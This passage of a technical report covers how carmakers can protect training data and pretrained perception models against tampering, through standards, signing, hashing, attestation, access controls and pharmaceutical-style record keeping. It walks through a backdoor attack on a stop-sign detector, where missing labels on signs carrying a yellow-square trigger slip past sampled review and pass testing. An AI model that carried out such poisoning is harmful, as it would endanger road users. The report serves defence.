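# Integrity of training data and pretrained models in safety-critical supply chains

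## Safety-certified machine learning and what it takes from suppliers

Cars, industrial machines and medical devices increasingly contain software that is trained on data rather than programmed line by line. To build a camera system that recognises pedestrians, for example, engineers train a neural network on labelled pictures, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels. The firm that sells the product rarely makes all the pictures, labels and starting weights itself. It buys or downloads some and reuses others from older projects. Anyone who tampers with them along the way could plant a failure in the product. Research on data and model integrity examines how a buyer might prevent such tampering, detect it, or tolerate the risk.

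The integrity of training data and pretrained models matters most in a safety function, a function that must meet a safety standard because its failure could injure people. Here, "certified ML component" means any machine-learned part of a safety function that someone has assessed against such a standard, with or without a formal certificate.

### Hazards, integrity levels and safety cases

For road vehicles, safety engineers use "safety" in the limited sense of functional safety, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as brakes that engage unprompted on a motorway. The governing standard is ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adapted from IEC 61508. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) contains its vocabulary.

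Engineers start with the whole vehicle, listing what could go wrong and rating each hazard on three scales: how bad the injuries would be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) calls this procedure hazard analysis and risk assessment. A lookup table turns the three scores into an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A (least strict) to D (strictest). Hazards that fall below A are rated QM, for "quality management", which is not an ASIL and requires only ordinary quality control.

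A worked case published by NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, shows how much the rating depends on those scores. A driver leaves a highway on a tightly curved ramp with adaptive cruise control still on. Because the radar cannot handle the curve, the car does not slow in time and hits the one ahead. Severity gets the top score, but the tables give exit ramps a low exposure score and treat the loss of an assistance system as easy to handle, so the hazard is rated QM. NHTSA found it unclear what evidence supported treating the loss as easy to handle. The worst driving situation sets the final rating, so a full analysis could end higher. Both of these judgments also assume ordinary traffic, but somebody who wants to cause a crash can choose the situation.

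Engineers derive safety requirements from the rated hazards and divide them up until each component has its own. They then write a safety case, or assurance argument, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Much of the evidence for a learned component is of a new kind, and *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists data quality assessments, robustness evaluations and performance figures under varied conditions.

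ISO 26262 assumes that a function is safe as designed, and deals with faults that make a system depart from the design. A camera model that misses a child in fog has no fault in that sense, because the chip works and the code runs as written, but the model isn't good enough. A second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise from insufficient specification or performance, and lists machine learning among the techniques most affected.

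The third document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends the other two to AI. It covers more than cameras. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to tune its performance, a case that ISO 21448 leaves out. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of AI that estimates a battery's charge, needed only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. ISO concluded that it could not set detailed requirements for acceptably low risk, because the applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast. Instead, ISO/PAS 8800 offers principles for a project-specific assurance argument, so a great deal depends on what each developer thinks to include. ISO lists the document as due for revision, and on 7 October 2026 it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements, as part of a planned series.

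None of the three is mainly about sabotage. ISO excludes cybersecurity threats from ISO 21448 and assigns attacks on vehicle security to another standard, ISO/SAE 21434. This division is hard to apply to a tampered model, because the cause is an attack but the symptom looks exactly like a performance insufficiency, in that the car fails to perceive its surroundings although nothing in it has broken.

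### A stop-sign detector

The running case is a worked example of ISO/PAS 8800 that the British standards body BSI published in January 2025. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) builds the safety argument for a model that finds traffic signs in video from a self-driving car.

The derivation starts from the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles of driving. Dividing this by the number of signs it will meet over that distance gives the tolerable chance of missing any single one. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so the system architect sets how many of them must contain a detection before the car can respond safely. The car's top speed and worst-case braking determine the distance at which this must happen. The resulting requirement, Safety Requirement 1 (SR1), is that the component must correctly detect stop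 signs on the vehicle's path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames where one exists within 80 metres.

Two further requirements limit false alarms, which can cause rear-end collisions, and position errors, which may not exceed 1.2 metres. Hawkins translates all three requirements into a target that machine-learning engineers can test, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how well the model finds objects, avoids reporting ones that aren't there, and locates them accurately. The model must meet the target in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when signs are obscured or damaged.

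### Who makes what

Carmakers, called OEMs in the industry, sell the complete vehicle. Tier-1 suppliers deliver whole systems, such as perception sensors, to the carmakers, and Tier-2 suppliers deliver components to the Tier-1s. A learned component passes through these companies and several others.

| Step | Who usually does it | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Carmaker, Tier-1, or a hired firm with camera cars | Raw recordings |
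| Labelling | Specialist firm, often a Tier-2 | Boxes and class names for each image |
| Pretraining | Outside laboratory or technology company, or an earlier project | Weights of a general model |
| Fine-tuning | Tier-1 or carmaker | Weights for the task, with test results |
| Compression | Tier-1, often with the chip maker's tools | Smaller weights that fit the car's computer |
| Deployment | Carmaker | Vehicle software; recordings from the road flow back |

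Pretraining produces a backbone, a general model that a developer adapts by adding task-specific layers or training it further. Fine-tuning is this further training, done on data for the developer's own task. Compression shrinks the resulting model, for instance by storing each weight with fewer digits.

Interviews with 19 people at five companies in the Swedish car industry suggest that buyers see little of the earlier steps (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023, *Automotive Perception Software Development*). One interviewee described a third-party company "driving around all this mileage and collecting data". Outside firms do more and more of the labelling, and another interviewee complained that hundreds of annotators had read the same specification differently. The buyer has to ask the labelling firm how it guarantees quality, and then judge the answer. A system safety engineer explained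 that ordinary suppliers share the details only at on-site joint reviews, because the details are their intellectual property. Yet the safety case needs traceability back to the data and labels.

*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes. It sorts the labelling errors they reported into 18 recurring types, from wrong class names to missing edge cases. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), a companion analysis of the interviews, reports that firms outsource labelling to save money, lose oversight, and often pay for expensive rework afterwards. The interviews covered a small number of well-placed people in one part of Europe, and none of them described sabotage, but they show that mistakes travel down the supply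 chain without anyone stopping them.

The BSI example follows the same pattern. Its roughly 52,000 images come from German roads, but the car will drive in Britain with a different camera. Too few of the images showed heavy rain, so the developers used generative AI to make more with rain and glare. The starting weights come from the perception system of an autonomous truck. Hawkins gives sensible reasons for each choice: the cameras perform comparably, staff spot-check the synthetic images, and trucks and cars meet similar scenes. These are all reasons to think the inputs suit the job, but the example does not cover whether anyone had tampered with them.

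When a vehicle uses a language model, the developer of the backbone may be outside the car industry. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), an appraisal of language models in vehicles, separates upstream from downstream assurance and finds the remedies in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for these models.

### Poisoning, backdoors and malware

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) updates the standard taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Only a few of the taxonomy's terms matter for supply chains.

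Data poisoning means deliberately changing training data or labels so that the trained model misbehaves. Model poisoning means tampering with a pretrained model, or its weights, that others will build on. Either can make the model worse overall, which testing tends to catch. The more worrying result is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger might be a phrase in a text, or a sticker on a stop sign, as in the first traffic-sign experiment. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants.

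Someone at the labelling firm could try to make the stop-sign detector overlook signs that bear a small yellow square by adding images of such signs without boxes around them. The training procedure takes a missing box to mean that there is nothing to detect. To a reviewer, each missing box looks like one of the industry's many labelling mistakes. In the BSI example, staff check a random sample of the labels. If 50 of the 52,000 images were poisoned, a sample of 1,000 would contain one of them on average, and none about 38% of the time.

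A model file can contain malware, a backdoor, or both. Some file formats, notably Python's pickle, can carry program code that runs as soon as someone opens the file. An attacker can use that code to steal passwords or take over the developer's computer, even if the model itself is sound. Security tools can look for such code, and a format that stores only numbers cannot contain it. A backdoor is stored in the model's weights, the same numbers that the model uses to recognise ordinary stop signs. No single weight looks suspicious, and the backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears in front of the camera, so a virus scan of the file cannot detect it.

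### Why the detector passes

Suppose a test set has 10,000 frames with a stop sign within 80 metres, and 5 of them contain the trigger. The backdoored detector misses all 5, so its attack success rate is 100%. It also misses 4% of the other 9,995, about 400 frames, for ordinary reasons such as glare or a branch in the way. Its score is therefore about 96%, with about 405 misses, and it passes SR1, which requires 95% and would allow 500 misses.

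Even a careful tester could not distinguish five extra misses from chance variation. A clean model with the same 4% miss rate would miss 400 frames on average, with a standard deviation of about 20 (√(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96)) depending on which frames are in the test. The variation is larger in practice because neighbouring video frames resemble each other. The set would need 105 triggered frames, over 1% of the total, before the detector failed SR1.

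Even five is a high estimate, because the attacker picks the trigger and has every reason to choose something that rarely occurs by accident. If it occurs naturally in one frame in a million, a 10,000-frame test has about a 1% chance of including it. If no test frame contains the trigger, the backdoored model can score exactly what a clean one would, and adding more such frames only measures the 4% more precisely without revealing the backdoor.

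Robustness testing does not close the gap either. Hawkins's list of conditions allows 1,728 combinations of rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage, and a sticker would presumably count as minor damage. But the detector generally works on signs with stickers and fails on only one design, so tests with other stickers would not reveal the failure.

An average detection rate does not protect a car when the misses all fall on the same sign. A car at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, and a camera running at 30 frames a second takes about 170 frames in that time. SR1 allows eight or nine of those frames to be misses. Scattered misses do little harm because the car's decision software draws on many frames, but a sticker stays on the sign for the whole approach, so the detector misses all 170. This need not cause a crash, since the car in Hawkins's example has parallel information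 channels, and a system of this kind might also use its GPS position to judge whether a stop sign is likely. But the safety case still assumes a 95% detection rate for the detector, when its actual rate for that sign is zero.

Hawkins lists evidence for "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties" among the verification requirements of ISO/PAS 8800. A backdoor is unintended functionality, and tests on ordinary frames cannot provide confidence that a model has no backdoor.

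There are four views on how to handle the risk of tampered training data and pretrained models. The first is to control where data and models come from, so that tampering is hard to do and easy to trace. The second is to inspect the finished model for backdoors, whatever its history. The third is to distrust outside models and limit what they can do. The fourth is that deliberate poisoning is a minor risk in industry, and that effort should go into preventing more likely failures. Supporters of these views disagree about whether attackers can reach the data at all, whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning and compression, what a clean scan proves, how to rate the risk, and who is responsible under standards, contracts and EU law.

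## First view: control the origin by signing, hashing and attestation

The backdoored stop-sign detector passed its tests because testers could not look for a trigger that only the attacker knew. Supporters of the first view conclude that buyers should focus on the stages before testing, so that nobody can change the data or weights unnoticed. A cryptographic check can show with near certainty that a file is the one its maker released.

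The main supporters of this view are Google, the chip maker NVIDIA, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) makes the fullest case for it. A pretrained model may reach its buyer through a model hub, a website where people upload and download models. Someone who breaks into the hub can swap the file for every customer at once, but customers who check the maker's signature will detect the swap. An attacker who wants to stay hidden then has to break into several systems, such as the one that trains the model and the one that issues signing certificates. Signatures also hold suppliers accountable, because a supplier that signs a false statement about its data leaves evidence, and customers can stop accepting its signatures.

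Hashing suits an industry in which suppliers treat their methods as intellectual property. A labelling firm can hand over a cryptographic hash of its dataset without revealing the images. If something goes wrong years later, an investigator can use the hash to check whether the data on the firm's disks are the data it delivered.

### How to sign a model

A pretrained backbone usually arrives as a folder containing the weights, a configuration file and perhaps a list of class names. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes how to sign such a folder with Sigstore, an open-source signing system.

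The signing program first hashes each file with a function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called a digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing one digit of one weight gives an unrelated digest. The function is designed to make it infeasible to find a second file with the same digest. The program can hash portions of very large files in parallel.

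It then lists every file's path and digest in a manifest, and the signature covers the whole list. Red Hat points out that if each file were signed separately, users could mix signed files that do not belong together. For example, an attacker could pair the current weights of the stop-sign detector with the configuration file of an older release in which class 14 meant a different sign, and the car would misread the sign even though both files were authentic.

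The maker signs the manifest with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key could have produced it. The signature goes into a separate file, so this method works with any model format.

A public key doesn't identify its owner, so the buyer also needs to know whose it is. Traditionally, an authority checks the owner's identity and issues a certificate. The owner then keeps the private key for years, and a thief who copies it can sign anything as the owner. Sigstore instead lets the signer log in with an existing account, such as a GitHub account, and issues a short-lived certificate for it. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the account can sign as its owner.

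Sigstore also records each signing event in a public log called Rekor. A company can search the log for signatures in its name that it never made.

Finally, the buyer runs verification software, which checks that the certificate belongs to the expected signer and that the signature fits the manifest, then hashes the files again and compares the digests. In Red Hat's demonstration, deleting one configuration file from a signed language model makes verification fail. CoSAI recommends verifying as late as possible, ideally just before loading the model from disk into memory. It also recommends that buyers first check the signer's identity against a written policy, which could include other rules, such as a ban on pickle files. A buyer who skips the identity check gains almost nothing from verification, since anyone can sign a poisoned model under their own name.

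### Who signs, and who checks

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) announced the first stable version of OpenSSF's signing software on 4 April 2025. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) published the signature format as a standard that others can implement. The format works with Sigstore, a company's own certificates or a bare key, so a supplier does not have to change how it manages keys.

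NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and NGC was the first major hub to do so. The worked example in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* is a model for dashboard cameras, similar to the stop-sign detector. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes another approach, which Google prototyped with Kaggle, a hub for models and datasets. In the prototype, the hub automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's identity.

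NVIDIA signs models just before publication and Kaggle's prototype signs them at upload, so a model that somebody alters between training and release still gets a valid signature. CoSAI warns that an insider could tamper with the model in this gap, and recommends signing it once when training ends and again at publication.

Signature checking lags behind signing. NIM, NVIDIA's packaged software for running models, compares file checksums automatically. This detects damaged downloads, but not tampering by an attacker who can also replace the expected checksums. To verify the signature, the user has to follow separate instructions in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, which include looking up the exact model version, downloading the model, signature and certificate, and running another program. A careful safety engineer will do this once, but to make the check routine, a carmaker would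 have to build it into the software that loads models and block any model that fails.

### Why datasets are harder

A finished model is a fixed set of files, but a training set keeps changing. Some web datasets are only lists of links to images, and whoever controls a linked site can later change the image. Developers also merge data from several suppliers, as in BSI's example, which combined German camera images with AI-generated rain. During training, the software shuffles the images into a new order on each pass, then crops, rotates and resizes them.

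A buyer can hash the dataset on delivery, but it may then sit in shared storage for months while people work on it. Ideally the software would check the pictures again as the network trains on them. An ordinary hash doesn't work for this, because hashing the same pictures in a different order gives a different digest.

Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, solved the ordering problem with a lattice hash, a type of hash that the software can add up. Their program hashes each picture x into a list of 32 numbers between 0 and 65,535, written h(x). The digest of a set S is the sum of these lists, position by position, discarding anything that overflows:

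H(S) = Σ h(x) mod 2¹⁶, summed over every x in S

A sum is the same in any order, so shuffling the pictures does not change the hash. If two sets A and B have no pictures in common, H(A ∪ B) = H(A) + H(B). The software can therefore process the data in small batches, and a supplier that withdraws a picture can subtract its hash without rehashing the rest.

Sentry keeps one running total of hashes per supplier. When a batch reaches graphics processor (GPU) memory, it hashes the images and adds each hash to its supplier's total before any cropping or resizing. After one full pass through the data, each total should equal the digest the supplier signed.

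Authentication adds modest overhead. With small batches, it took 13% of the time spent loading and preparing the data for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, and 5% for a set of 40,000 text samples. The same checks took 41% and 76% on an ordinary processor. Going from one data source to 128 made authentication 15% slower. Gan and Ghodsi did not test driving footage, and these percentages may not carry over to it, because a full-HD camera frame has about 2,000 times as many bytes as a CIFAR-10 image.

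Some of Sentry's design choices matter more for safety than its speed. The totals are complete only after a full pass, when the network has already trained on every picture, including any that somebody changed. If a total is wrong, the developer has to discard the weights or return to a checkpoint, a copy saved earlier in training. A separate hashing pass before training would avoid this but would require reading all the data twice.

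Labels are a bigger gap. Gan and Ghodsi compute an image's digest from its pixels and store the label next to it. The attacker in the running example, who wants to delete the box around a stop sign, could therefore do so without changing the digest. The developer can close this gap by hashing the image and its boxes together, but has to think of doing so.

Sentry's 64-byte digest also looks short. An attacker who can alter thousands of samples can look for changes whose hashes cancel out in the sum, so an additive hash must be much longer than an ordinary one to give the same protection. The Facebook library whose method Sentry follows uses at least 2,048 bytes. A longer digest would slow the additions somewhat, but safety-critical users should probably accept that.

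Gan and Ghodsi assume that the supplier is honest. Sentry detects only changes made after the supplier signs, so data that the supplier poisoned before signing will pass. Standards for the handover are at an early stage. The European standards body ETSI has published a report that reviews existing data-sharing protocols and looks for gaps that future standards could fill.

### Attestations that tie data, code and weights together

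A signature covers only the file, but a safety engineer also wants to know how the file was made. An attestation is a signed statement about how it was made. CoSAI distinguishes integrity claims (this model has this digest), provenance claims (this process made the model from these inputs) and property claims (such as a test score).

Ordinary software already has a scheme for the second kind, called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). At its first build level, the build process produces a record of how it made the program. At the second, a hosted service creates and signs the record. At the third, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the steps the developer controls.

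A sceptical buyer can sometimes check ordinary software by compiling it again and comparing the results, but this rarely works for a neural network. Training involves randomness, and small differences between chips change the weights, so two runs of the same training procedure usually produce different files. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, list this variation among the obstacles to checking how a model was made. They also find that no efficient mechanism yet binds attestations about training data to the resulting model. In 2025 the OpenSSF group was still planning dataset signatures and training-data metadata.

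The safety argument for the stop-sign detector would need a chain of records covering every step, roughly as follows.

| Step | What the signed record would have to contain | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Digest of every recording, with camera, place, date and uploader | Whether somebody staged the scene |
| Synthetic images | Digest of the generator, its settings and its outputs | Whether the generator was clean |
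| Labelling | Digest of each image together with its boxes; version of the instructions; who drew and who approved each box | Whether the boxes are right |
| Pretraining | Digest of the truck model's weights, with a similar record for its own data | Whether the truck model's maker was honest |
| Fine-tuning | Digests of data, code, settings, starting weights and resulting weights | Whether the data contain a trigger |
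| Compression | Digests before and after; version of the tool | Whether the smaller model behaves like the larger one |
| Testing | Digests of the test set and the compressed model, with the score against the 0.90 target | How the model behaves on triggered inputs |

Fine-tuning and compression change the weights, so the truck maker's signature does not match the new file. To keep the chain of signatures intact, each company must sign its own output and refer to the digest of what it received. CoSAI treats such chains as the second of three stages of maturity, after plain signatures and before detailed attestations that software can compare with a buyer's policy. It expects partners to be at different stages for some time. If the truck model comes with only a plain signature, the record goes back no further, and the safety case has to include this limitation.

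With a complete chain, the engineer could show that the model in the car is the one that passed the tests, and that it came from the inputs the company approved. Without that evidence, the test results might belong to a different file. But the chain would not show that the inputs were harmless. CoSAI itself says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and leaves those to testing and validation.

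### Malware with a valid signature

In June 2026 attackers gained control of the signing process at Red Hat, the business software company. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), someone took over a GitHub account and pushed unauthorised changes to the company's code. The software firm Cloudsmith adds that the account belonged to an employee and that the changes, which nobody reviewed, included a small workflow that requested publishing credentials from GitHub. The attackers used these credentials to publish infected packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software.

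Microsoft (2026) counted 32 infected packages across more than 90 versions in the campaign known as Miasma. A script in each ran automatically on installation and stole passwords and keys for GitHub, npm and the major cloud services. Microsoft found that the packages carried "authentic provenance signatures" because they came through Red Hat's legitimate publishing workflow. A buyer who verified the signatures would have correctly concluded that Red Hat's own system had published the packages.

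The malware then spread by republishing packages from the accounts of developers it infected. Microsoft calls the provenance on these later packages forged, although the malware obtained it through Sigstore's own services. The security firm GitGuardian, writing about a later attack that carried the Miasma name, argues that the attackers forged nothing, because the build system "signed the malware honestly". GitGuardian's description is more useful to a buyer, because stronger cryptography would not stop attackers who have obtained the right to use it.

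CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* describes an attack before Miasma, in May 2026, in which 42 compromised packages also had valid SLSA provenance. It concludes that provenance is still necessary but no longer sufficient, and recommends that a publishing service accept requests only from one named workflow on one named branch of the code. A carmaker could apply the same rule to models. Instead of accepting any model signed by the supplier, it could require a signature from the supplier's training pipeline, running the reviewed version of its code, so that an attacker would have to get past the review.

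The damage to Red Hat's products seems to have been small. Red Hat released no new version of the affected web console while the infected packages were available, and its process strips installation scripts anyway. The security firm Wiz, in *Miasma* (2026), found at least 32 infected releases that visibly differed from the source code in their repositories. The registry had withdrawn most of them by early afternoon on the day of disclosure.

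A poisoned model would be much harder to catch in this way. Weights have no readable source code to compare them with, and retraining gives a different file even when nobody has tampered with anything. The attacker could also use the stolen credentials to reach training data, which companies often keep in the cloud services whose keys the malware collected.

### Who may change what

Miasma shifts the focus from files to people and accounts. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends strict access controls, tamper-proof logs and programmes against insider threats for the most advanced general-purpose models. Smaller models need the same measures. For a detector, the obvious places to protect are the data store, the labelling tool and the saved checkpoints.

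Gan and Ghodsi cite a real insider attack, in which an intern sabotaged AI models at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and they blame such attacks on missing authenticity checks. This explanation is only partly convincing, because a signature check would catch an intern who altered a model after someone else signed it, but not one who had permission to sign or who changed the training code beforehand.

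Poisoning the data is much harder when no single account can both upload pictures and label them. The yellow-square attack on the stop-sign detector needs pictures with the square and missing boxes around the signs. An annotator who can edit boxes but not pictures cannot add the square, and has to choose a trigger that already occurs in the data. A camera crew that can upload pictures but not label them can stick squares on real signs, but an honest annotator will still draw the boxes.

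Two-person approval is the other standard defence. Nobody reviewed the changes behind Miasma. If a second employee had been required to approve any change to the publishing workflow, the attackers would have had to fool or compromise a second person. The rule has to cover every branch from which the workflow can run. Cloudsmith reports that the attackers used "orphan" commits, which sit outside the project's normal history, where a rule for the main branch may not apply.

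For labels, the equivalent is to have two annotators label each image independently and a third person settle the differences. If a malicious annotator leaves out a box, the two sets of labels disagree, and the third person can restore the box even without suspecting sabotage. Labelling everything twice roughly doubles the cost, so a developer might do it only for classes such as stop signs, where a miss is dangerous.

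Checkpoints take less effort to sign because the training system can do it automatically as it saves each one. If an engineer later edits the file, the signature will no longer match. None of this protects a buyer from a supplier whose managers want a backdoor, since they control the accounts, the reviewers and the keys.

### After the check

Verification also covers only the moment of hashing. Someone may change the weights afterwards, while the software loads them into memory or runs them. Spoczynski and Melara call this the gap between the time of check and the time of use. The gap widens when a CPU hashes the weights and then copies them to the GPU.

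On 29 October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium published research on this gap. Its *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) announces a demonstration, made with NVIDIA, that compromising the underlying infrastructure can affect a model's reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it. Eclypsium warns, for example, that a subtle change could make a code-writing model start choosing unsafe components. Possible entry points include drivers, memory controllers and firmware (the software built into hardware). Geller's *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026) reports that the easiest target is the host computer, including its operating system and graphics drivers.

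The research concerns AI systems in general, and a car's computer is a different target. An attacker would have to reach each vehicle or get into the update system, and with that much control might find it simpler to interfere with the brakes than with the camera. The servers that train the detector are a greater concern. If somebody alters the weights in memory during training, the system saves and signs the altered version, which then passes every later check.

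Attackers can also tamper with data on shared cloud computers. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes an attack in which one user of a shared GPU accesses memory in a pattern that flips bits in another user's data. The researchers succeeded only after many failed attempts. A company can avoid sharing a GPU with strangers by renting whole machines.

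To close the gap, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) propose hashing the weights on the GPU that will run them, inside a protected environment whose state the hardware can attest. Their design includes the fast hashing, but the hardware attestation depends on an Intel technology that they list as still to come. A newer proposal from the company OPAQUE ties weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

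In the car, frequent checks at least take little time. Gan and Ghodsi measured up to 26 seconds to hash a language model of about 8.6 gigabytes on an ordinary processor. At that rate, hashing a 100-megabyte detector takes about 0.3 seconds, so the car could check it at every start and again while driving. Repeated checks catch accidental corruption and clumsy tampering, but they do little against an attacker who controls the computer that does the hashing, because that attacker can make it report a match.

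## Keeping training data to the standard of pharmaceutical records

A signature on the stop-sign dataset shows that nobody has changed it since the labelling firm signed it, but not how the labels were made. Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. An inspector who visits a factory a year after it made a batch of tablets cannot watch the quality tests, and has to judge from the records whether somebody really ran them and got the results on file. US and European rules therefore prescribe in detail how to keep such records. One form of the first view would apply the same standard to training data, so that every box around a stop sign has a documented history.

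### The ALCOA+ properties

Inspectors use the acronym ALCOA for the properties of a good record, which should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. Stan Woollen coined it in the early 1990s at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Data Quality and the Origin of ALCOA* (Woollen, 2010) traces the properties themselves to several older FDA regulations, above all the 1978 rules on good laboratory practice.

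A record is attributable if it shows who made it and what it describes. Under the laboratory rules, whoever enters or changes data must date the entry or change and sign or initial it. When a machine collects the data, the laboratory must identify the person responsible for the input. A record is legible if others can read it for as long as they need it, so the rules require ink and forbid corrections that hide the earlier entry. A record is contemporaneous if staff make it at the time of the observation. An original record is the first one made, or an exact copy of it. According to Woollen, the requirement for accuracy is mostly implicit in the duties to follow the study plan and to make the final report match the raw data.

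According to the compliance-data firm Redica, the list later grew to ALCOA+, with input from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The four additions are complete (failed and repeated tests stay in), consistent (entries follow a sensible order and their dates agree), enduring (the record outlasts the paper or disk it started on) and available (an inspector can get it on request).

### The rules behind the acronym

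The FDA's 2016 draft guidance for drug makers defined data integrity as the completeness, consistency and accuracy of data. It expected data to have all five ALCOA properties, and accepted a true copy in place of the original. *Data Integrity and the FDA* (2020), published by AFDO, an association of food and drug officials, quotes this guidance but notes that the term has no legal definition. The binding duties for electronic records are in Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. Its section *Controls for closed systems* (eCFR) requires companies to limit access to authorised people and hold them accountable for what they sign. Companies must also keep a time-stamped audit trail that the computer generates whenever someone creates, modifies or deletes a record. Changes may not obscure earlier information, and companies must keep the audit trail for as long as the record.

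The EU counterpart is Annex 11 of its guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), which covers computerised systems and was last revised in 2011. In July 2025 EU inspectors and PIC/S, an international scheme for cooperation between medicines inspectorates, published a much longer draft, PIC/S's *Annex 11*. The draft would require a personal account for every user and treat a shared account that can change data as a violation of data integrity in itself. The audit trail would have to record who made each change, when, and the old and new values, and the software would prompt the user for a reason. Nobody could edit the trail. Only an administrator with no part in production could switch it off, and doing so would leave an entry.

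Someone not directly involved in the work would then review the trail, normally before the company releases the batch. PIC/S accepts that reading every entry may not be effective and wants reviewers to concentrate on the risky ones. The draft would require companies to consider how vulnerable their data are to deliberate as well as accidental alteration, so it explicitly covers sabotage, unlike the main car-safety standards.

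A companion draft, Annex 22, covers AI. Neither text was in force in late 2026. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) set the fourth quarter of the year for sending both final texts to the European Commission, but in April EMA still had about 2,900 consultation comments on Annex 11 to review in detail, as Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations*. Annex 22 drew another 1,300 comments and was still a consultation draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication of Annex 22 in early 2027. The 2011 version of Annex 11 still applies until a revised one takes effect, as the software vendor Scilife points out.

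### Annex 22 protects the test data

PIC/S's *Annex 22* applies to AI models in critical steps of making medicines. It allows only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input, as the stop-sign detector does. It excludes generative AI from critical uses, but EMA is reconsidering this and held a workshop on possible safeguards in summer 2026, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*.

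The detailed PIC/S data rules concern test data. Developers would have to verify that test labels are correct to a very high standard, for instance by having several experts check them independently. They would keep the test set in a single repository with access control and an audit trail, keep no copies elsewhere, and record when and how often they used it. Nobody who trains the model should have seen the test data. If a company is too small for that, a person who has seen it may work on training only alongside a colleague who has not. PIC/S also advises against AI-generated test data, and developers who use it would need to justify it fully. This advice would cover the synthetic rain and glare in Hawkins's example if the developers tested on those images.

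There are very few requirements for training data. The drug maker would need to hold and review the documentation even when a supplier trained the model, and would need a way to detect unauthorised changes to the model after testing. The emphasis on test data is deliberate, and EMA's 2022 concept paper on revising Annex 11 already put the main focus there for AI models, according to GMP Publishing.

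Protecting the test set is the wrong focus for defending against a backdoor. It stops developers from tuning a model to the test, but the backdoored stop-sign detector passes even when the test set is protected. The draft also includes a review of the image features behind the model's decisions, for instance with heat maps. This could draw attention to the yellow square, but only if some test images contain one.

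### Attempts to extend the rules to machine learning

The consultancy TechnoLynx's *EU GMP Annex 11* goes further than the regulators. It argues that under the existing Annex 11, training data, model versions and predictions are GMP data that need an audit trail, and any retraining is a system change that the company must assess. This is TechnoLynx's interpretation, as the existing annex dates from 2011 and does not mention AI.

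In March 2026 the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2026), known as PAS 63621, on managing the data used to train and test AI in medical devices. BSI describes it as the sector's first unified framework for such data. It covers the data from planning to disposal, and outside data suppliers can use it too. Manufacturers must define requirements for tracing data that take account of provenance and dataset versions, and must check whether the data could contribute to a hazardous situation. An annex lists 17 quality characteristics that overlap heavily with ALCOA+, including accuracy, completeness, consistency, authenticity, availability and traceability. IEC also defines "integrity insurance" (presumably assurance), which can include preventing unauthorised modification.

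The document is a publicly available specification, which IEC withdraws automatically after four years. It requires traceability only "as appropriate", so a manufacturer may leave it out if it documents a justification. IEC also doesn't prescribe the format or detailed content of the records. Manufacturers therefore choose how finely to trace their data, and a version number for a whole dataset cannot show who deleted one particular box.

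### ALCOA+ for the stop-sign dataset

Carmakers do not have to follow any of these pharmaceutical rules, but a carmaker could ask its labelling firm to work as if they applied.

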